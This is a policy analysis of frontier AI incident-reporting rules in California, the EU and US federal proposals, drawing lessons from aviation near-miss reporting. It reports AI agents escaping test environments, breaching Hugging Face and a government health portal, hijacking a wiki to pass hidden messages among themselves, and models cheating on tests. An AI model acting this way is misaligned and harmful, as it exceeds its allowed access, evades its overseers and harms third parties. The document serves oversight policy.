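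The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would leave out the research model however "testing" is defined. It might also leave out GPT-5.6 Sol. As Broadband Breakfast describes the revenue test, an operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which is impossible for a new model. The bill's sponsors could fix all three problems by defining an incident by what the model did and dropping the conditions about release and revenue.

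### The Medicare portal and the limits of a deadline

The incident at the Medicare portal, an Australian government health website, raises the separate issue of speed. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government in September.

A deadline could have shortened only part of that delay. Even if OpenAI made the discovery on the last day of August, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 15 September and New York's 72-hour deadline on 3 September. But at least a month had passed between the access and the discovery, and a deadline that starts on discovery cannot shorten that period. To shorten it, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, or let website owners find out whose agents had visited their sites.

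Another case from the same year shows that outsiders may notice first. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers uncovered the episode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company commented. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission, which would not reveal the filing date, so the public cannot judge whether the company reported promptly.

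### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53. According to the wording Engadget quotes, the duty would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" would bring in some failed attempts. However, the proposed duty is to monitor, and a company can monitor its models without telling anyone what it finds. The wording also concerns harm to third parties, so it might not cover what OpenAI's staff found inside their own network on 5 July.

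GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, goes further. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
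4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the whole industry.

Most of these correspond to something that went wrong in July. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned before 20 July whose agents had attacked it. An independent investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept OpenAI's limits on dates and subjects.

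A duty to report near misses during training would have mattered most, because it could have produced a warning before the break-in. If the 15-day deadline had run from around 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents on the internet, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it had run from the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have required that report by 30 June. A warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. But an official who asked why the tests were continuing might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the problem.

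### Voluntary channels for near misses

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets defined criteria. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

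OpenAI did some of each in July. It shared the software flaw with the supplier, removed the agents' access as part of its response, and notified the EU. Distinguishing these activities is useful because they need different rules. For example, responders need to act within hours, while a full analysis of causes can take weeks. Laws can allow for this by requiring a brief notice first and details later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

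The Forum argues that companies should report near misses voluntarily, since they will share less with one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. Its members also have an interest in keeping mandatory duties narrow. The Forum says its members' agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities led to concrete security improvements in its first year. It published its brief on 12 May, the same day that one of OpenAI's agents left its first note for the others. The events of May and June seem to fall within that agreement, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI shared them. Hugging Face is not a member, so it might not have received a warning even if OpenAI had.

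### The aviation model

American aviation has long experience with near-miss reports. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and crashed into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

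The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports under the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

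People who file reports get two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA will also waive the penalty for a violation it learns about in some other way, if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation when it waives the penalty.

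NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. These totals show that many people will admit mistakes to a recipient they trust, but not how often the mistakes happen. If reports of one kind of error rose from 400 to 600 in a year, pilots might be making the error more often or just reporting it more often. NASA does not verify most of the reports, and it cautions that a count of them gives only a minimum for the number of events. The reports are most useful for showing that a hazard exists and how it arises.

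#### What would carry over to AI

That strength suits frontier AI, where regulators are still learning what can go wrong and have too few serious incidents for useful statistics. NASA's confidentiality would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and readers would probably recognise the one responsible. A government could keep such reports from the public, but the developer would still have to trust the officials who read them.

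An AI scheme could also take reports from individuals, as aviation does. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents on the internet in May and the on-call staff saw them probing the network in June, but the leaders who needed to know did not understand what was happening. A confidential channel would let an engineer describe such an event without accusing the company of breaking the law. An engineer who saw a strange log file in May might have doubted that SB 53's whistleblower rules would protect them if they reported it.

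### Too many reports, or too much risk in reporting

The Forum shares the worry of Bommasani and colleagues that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones, and adds that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. The risk of too many trivial reports is real because models misbehave in tests all the time. OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past runs, and most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a program, which no agency would want reported every time.

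But a definition can include near misses without including every minor event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, which is too broad by itself for a legal duty. A narrower rule might cover any case where a model gets past a control meant to isolate it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the agents that reached the internet on 26 May and those that took over an internal service in June, but not the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May. Developers could send summaries of lesser events every few months. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones.

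The objection about self-incrimination is harder to answer. The US constitutional right against self-incrimination protects individuals, not companies, so a legislature can compel a company to report. But a report filed in June about escaping agents would have been strong evidence in July that OpenAI knew of the danger. A developer that expects this may file vague reports or look less closely for problems. Kolt and colleagues proposed liability safe harbours to reduce this reluctance.

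An overly generous safe harbour would let a company escape responsibility by reporting a danger and then ignoring it. The limits could follow the aviation rules. A regulator could agree not to use a near-miss report as evidence and to reduce penalties for honest mistakes, while remaining free to prove the same facts from other sources. The protection would not cover deliberate violations or accidents, which for AI would mean incidents that harm someone outside the company. Under those terms, OpenAI could have reported the events of May and June with some protection, but it would have had none for the break-in at Hugging Face. It also would have had no protection from lawsuits by Hugging Face, because a regulator cannot waive another party's claims unless a legislature gives it that power.

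## The European Union's prescribed reports to a regulator

The European Union gives developers more detailed reporting instructions than California does, and most of the information goes to a regulator instead of the public. The AI Act sets out the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 specifies what a developer can file to meet them. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), receives the filings. The duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

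### Duties on all models and extra duties on the most capable

The Act applies to "providers", the companies that place a model on the EU market. A Commission release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. Every provider of such a model must:

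- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The Act requires providers to publish only one of the four documents, the training summary. The Commission supplies a template for it, in which providers list the main data collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

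Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike California's law, the Act has no revenue test. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model while the company is still training it.

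Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and attack. The Code matters because the Act doesn't say how to carry out these duties.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter covers the basic duties. It includes a form that every signatory can fill in for each model, and each item is marked as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or more than one of these.

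| Part of the form | What the provider states | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it is based on, and a way to confirm the model's identity, such as a file hash | Mostly all three |
| Model properties | Architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and the main design choices | All three, but downstream providers do not see the design choices |
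| Distribution and use | Sales channels, licence, acceptable uses, and the hardware and software needed | Mostly all three |
| Training process | Main steps, key decisions and the reasons for them | Authorities only |
| Data | Type, origin and amount of data, how the provider obtained and filtered it, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Authorities; downstream providers see type, origin and filtering |
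| Computing power and energy | Training time, operations and energy used, and how the provider measured them | Authorities only |

Providers must keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years. Downstream providers receive their part without asking, but authorities have to request information from it. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies that each request will state its legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must send their requests through the AI Office. The Office therefore does not hold a complete set of forms, and a badly completed form may go unnoticed until someone asks for it.

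The form produces comparable answers because most of its items are facts given in a set unit or chosen from a short list of options. An official could compare ten companies' figures for training compute in an afternoon. But the form has no field for the results of dangerous-capability tests, so the official would learn little from those figures about which model was riskiest.

### The Model Report

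Information about a model's dangers goes into the Safety and Security Model Report, which only providers of systemic-risk models write. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the report's contents.

| Part of the report | What the developer states | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Capabilities, tendencies, training methods, versions, and actual and expected uses, including inside the company | The principles the model should follow and the requests it should refuse |
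| Reasons for going ahead | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how the company reached its decision | The safety margins used, and any outside advice that informed the decision |
| Risk assessment | Every relevant test result, how testers ran and scored the test, and how they drew out the model's best performance | At least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test, with more on request |
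| Protections | Safeguards and their limits, and the kinds of thief the security measures should stop | How far the security measures match recognised standards |
| Outside reviews | Reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers | A justification if there were none |
| Wider changes | Developments that could alter the risks of AI generally, such as reasoning that people find harder to read | Details of the new technique or design |

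The random samples are the most unusual requirement. If a company writes that its model gave no useful help with a pathogen, an official can read five of the model's answers and judge whether that claim is fair. Five answers are too few to measure how often a model does something, but they can reveal a badly designed test, such as one in which the model refused every question and the testers recorded the refusals as inability.

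The report must also give the conditions of each test, which California's law does not require. The AI Office could therefore see when two developers had passed the same biology test under different conditions. Each company would still set its own pass mark, because the Code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk but lets them choose those levels. Companies have less choice over which risks to assess. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so no company can omit one of these categories because its results would look bad.

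A signatory sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. If it is acting in good faith but needs more time, it can send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. This extension partly addresses the complaint that release deadlines make safety staff rush, but it also allows a model to be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the test results.

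Companies must update the report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. If their own change is the cause, such as giving the model new tools, they must update the report before making it. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and list what they changed and why. This list resembles the remedy Zhu proposed for unannounced changes to safety frameworks, although only officials see it.

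### Deadlines for incidents

The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was, or may have been, involved.

| First report due within | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out |
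| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

The shortest reporting deadlines apply to events that can spread while officials wait, which probably explains why companies must report a power cut sooner than a death. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company sends updates every four weeks after the first notice and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports give the timeline, the harm, the model's role in it, the root cause and the corrective action, far more than the "short and plain statement" California requires. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give users a way to report them.

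The Code requires companies to report a stolen model even if nobody is hurt, which California does not. But the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and damage to property or the environment, without mentioning cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft of weights that causes no further damage.

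### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every provider. A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to show that it meets those duties. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a briefing by the law firm AKD, describes the benefits as less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Act reserves the term "presumption of conformity" for formal European technical standards, so CSET goes too far in applying it to the Code. A signatory can still break the law, though the Commission may take its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

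Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI accepted only the safety chapter, saying in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

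Kaplan had a point, because several of the Code's details, such as the random samples and the five-day deadline for cyber breaches, do not appear in the Act. But a company that refuses to sign must still report, and it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta therefore does not have to follow the Code's format, but it must justify each substitute. This makes it harder for a regulator to compare Meta's documents with OpenAI's, because the two sets need not cover the same points.

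### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

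The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information needed, the deadline and the possible fines. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined solely for refusing to answer. California's disaster agency has no comparable power.

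#### Every use so far

The Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but 24 August is more likely because Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

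More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said about ten developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety and about 20 companies about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In October she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

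On safety, Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, reports that the Office asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The G7 questionnaire left several of these questions open. The Office also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, so companies learned something about the standard it would apply.

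A further round of questions dealt with incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about break-ins by their models before these became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said on 9 November that the Office had sent both companies more questions the previous Friday. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

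In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly announced any model evaluation, market restriction or fine under the new powers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who reminded developers in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

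Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers models a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the duty arises only once the harm has begun to spread. Article 55 may be a firmer basis for covering such models, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. No court has ruled on whether that requirement covers a model the company never intended to sell.

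### Whether the AI Office can use what it receives

The unit that oversees frontier models is small, with 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other reports give 35 or 37. The whole AI Office has about 145. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people, though it is not clear how many will work on frontier models. A researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* thought overseeing the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people, and eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Both of these higher figures come from people who want stricter oversight, and the Commission does not appear to have published its own assessment.

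The unit should be able to read all the reports. If ten developers each had two models that needed a report and an update every year, the unit would receive 40 documents, about one per staff member. Checking the reports is much harder, because verifying a test result requires access to the model, computing power, and people who know how to draw out the model's abilities. Before it had legal powers, the Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, Stan reported in August.

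The unit has also struggled to hire. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, says that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. EU salaries compete poorly with those at AI companies. Outside experts partly make up for the shortage. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. The panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs, which gives it some influence over what the Office investigates.

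Virkkunen told ECO that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and could not rely on companies to know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been. The Code requires a report on each serious incident but no regular total, and it cannot make a company report incidents it has not noticed. More staff would not solve either problem. A short quarterly list of escapes from test environments would address the lack of a regular total and give companies a reason to look harder for incidents they have missed.

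Information from other people can also reveal gaps. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers and a complaints procedure for downstream companies. The complaint tool for the general public does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so an outside researcher who spots a breach has no equivalent formal route. Dagens PS reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology is concerned that a small office will spend its time on the cyber incidents in the headlines and neglect other risks. The first safety requests, on model theft, outside testing and monitoring, came soon after several such incidents.

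### Too much paperwork, or too little in public

Companies object mainly to the burden and the risk of exposing secrets. Google signed the Code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that steps that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The Commission is sensitive to these objections. In February 2025 Virkkunen said that Brussels had to avoid adding reporting obligations for companies, according to Realitatea's *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*, which cited a Financial Times interview.

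The reporting burden seems a weak objection for frontier developers. Only about ten companies received the safety requests, and each already runs most of the tests and writes a system card, so the extra work is the justification, the samples and the updates. Confidential filing also protects trade secrets from competitors, unless someone leaks or steals the files. The burden is more serious for a smaller company whose model crosses the computing threshold without being especially dangerous. The Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and reduces the work for any model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

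The opposite complaint is that the public sees too little. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Commission also did not name the companies that received its August requests until October, and it declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Outsiders cannot check unpublished reports. In California, public access to OpenAI's framework and system cards was the only reason the Midas Project noticed that the company had published no risk tiers.

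An open letter from three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, adds that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, among other things. Such checks would answer the part of the secrecy objection that matters most for safety, because they would give the public a reason to trust reports it cannot see.

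Confidentiality is well justified for dangerous technical details and for admissions that rivals or plaintiffs could exploit. It is much harder to justify for the number of incident reports, the time between discovery and filing, or the names of companies that have missed a deadline, all of which the Office could publish without revealing how any model works. The Office could also compare each confidential Model Report with the public system card for the same model, and ask the company to correct the card wherever the two conflict.

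## Federal attempts at a national reporting rule in the United States

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report to the government about their models. A presidential order that required such reports was in force for less than 15 months. Later attempts have relied on a communications regulator, voluntary agreements and a bill in Congress that, as introduced, would override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois.

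### The 2023 duty to report large training runs

President Joe Biden created the first federal duty in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. A president needs authority from Congress to demand information from companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The order applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that the states later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

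- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make it safer.

The question about weights covered information that few companies published.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any covered training it had carried out or planned to carry out in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

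Under this design, the same officials would have written the questions and read the answers, and they could have asked every developer the same questions. They would also have learned about some models before training began. But the order covered only tests that a developer had run, and it did not require incident reports.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the bureau had issued a final rule. Critics had questioned whether Congress had intended a defence production law to be used to oversee commercial AI, and no court ruled on the question. Congress could have removed that doubt by passing a statute, which a new president could not have revoked by executive order.

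### The Federal Communications Commission's assignment

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 mainly aimed to stop state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. It also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to open a proceeding on a possible reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws.

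The order did not specify what developers would report, so the FCC could have written a strict standard or one that required almost nothing but still displaced SB 53. The FCC's legal position was also weak, because an agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers concern communication by wire and radio. A company that sells access to an AI model does not clearly fall within those powers.

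The assignment does not appear to have produced a standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws up to late November 2026: the December order, a legislative framework the White House published in March, and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of them is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws.

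### Early access to models

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. The order does not require officials to disclose how they assess models. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

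Companies may feel pressure to comply even though compliance is voluntary. That summer the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suspects that developers expected to be worse off if they resisted than if they complied.

Officials with access to the models can learn more than a company reports. They can run the same tests on every model under the same conditions, so companies do not choose the tools, the number of attempts or the pass mark. Companies also cannot leave out a bad result from a test that the government ran.

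However, officials learn little about a company by testing its model. Thirty days of tests might show that the model can write working attack code, but not whether a thief could copy its weights, how the company's staff had used it for the past six months, or whether it had escaped from a test environment. A review before release would also miss any model the company never planned to release, such as the research model behind much of the damage in the Hugging Face breach. Officials need a report from the company to learn about these things.

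Secrecy further limits the value of the tests, because state officials and the public cannot act on results they never see. De Mooy accepts that some technical findings should stay classified, but she wants the government to publish its review criteria and annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Export controls on computer hardware offer a precedent, since the government publishes the performance figures that bring a product under the rules but keeps its assessment methods secret.

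### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These arrangements could improve supervision inside each company, but the government will learn of the findings only if someone passes them on. The signatories later promised to hire an auditor by the end of December, but that promise set no deadline for a report.

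The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that hired a weak auditor or withheld the results would face no penalty under it. It is a much weaker source of information for officials than the 2023 order, which at least listed questions companies had to answer.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce development and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

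The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law but differs on who decides what a report contains. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could also prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for the bill's other reports.

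The Under Secretary could use these powers to create a common reporting standard, for example by making every developer state the pass mark, the tools and the number of attempts for each test in the same format. But the bill allows rules on format without requiring them, and it does not name any tests, so a reluctant Under Secretary could leave those choices to the companies, as California does.

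#### Which companies it covers

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; incident notices |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
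| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test reaches some companies that California exempts from its heavier duties. For example, a start-up that had earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on its models would be a large developer under the bill, but its revenue would be far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up that had spent the same amount but sold nothing would still escape the heavier duties.

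The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

#### What developers would publish and report

The release report would contain the same basic facts as California's, along with the developer's risk assessments and their results. Developers would provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, making it easier to compare many reports at once. They could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no right to receive.

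The bill is less clear about how much officials can see of the yearly audit that checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. One clause gives them access to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while another appears to entitle them to the unredacted version.

The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, which would remove the main obstacle to reporting the Hugging Face breach under California's law. The bill would also cover models that a company uses without releasing them.

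If the bill had been in force, OpenAI might have had to file a notice before the attack on Hugging Face began. Its incident responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that discovery supported a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a frontier model, the notice would have been due on 8 July. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it still controlled a model it could switch off.

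The bill omits one source of information that California protects. The June draft had whistleblower protections, but the July bill has none.

#### Independent verification

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. Unlike the compliance auditor, it would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate.

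The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model because no one can measure the probability of a catastrophe precisely. Suppose two verifiers expect benefits worth $100 billion and agree that the worst accident would cost $5 trillion. One puts the chance of that accident at 1 per cent, calculates an expected loss of $50 billion, and approves the model. The other puts the chance at 3 per cent, calculates an expected loss of $150 billion, and rejects it.

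Each verifier would also propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. A government could therefore be unable to compare reports on two developers from different verifiers, unless the Under Secretary used the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. This protection might make verifiers more willing to take the work, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

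#### Penalties and emergency powers

The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting or verification rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue. The rules on false statements are narrower than California's. They cover knowing falsehoods in release reports, false information in registration statements, and material misstatements or omissions in the reports that the largest developers file after each assessment, but not a developer's other public statements about catastrophic risk.

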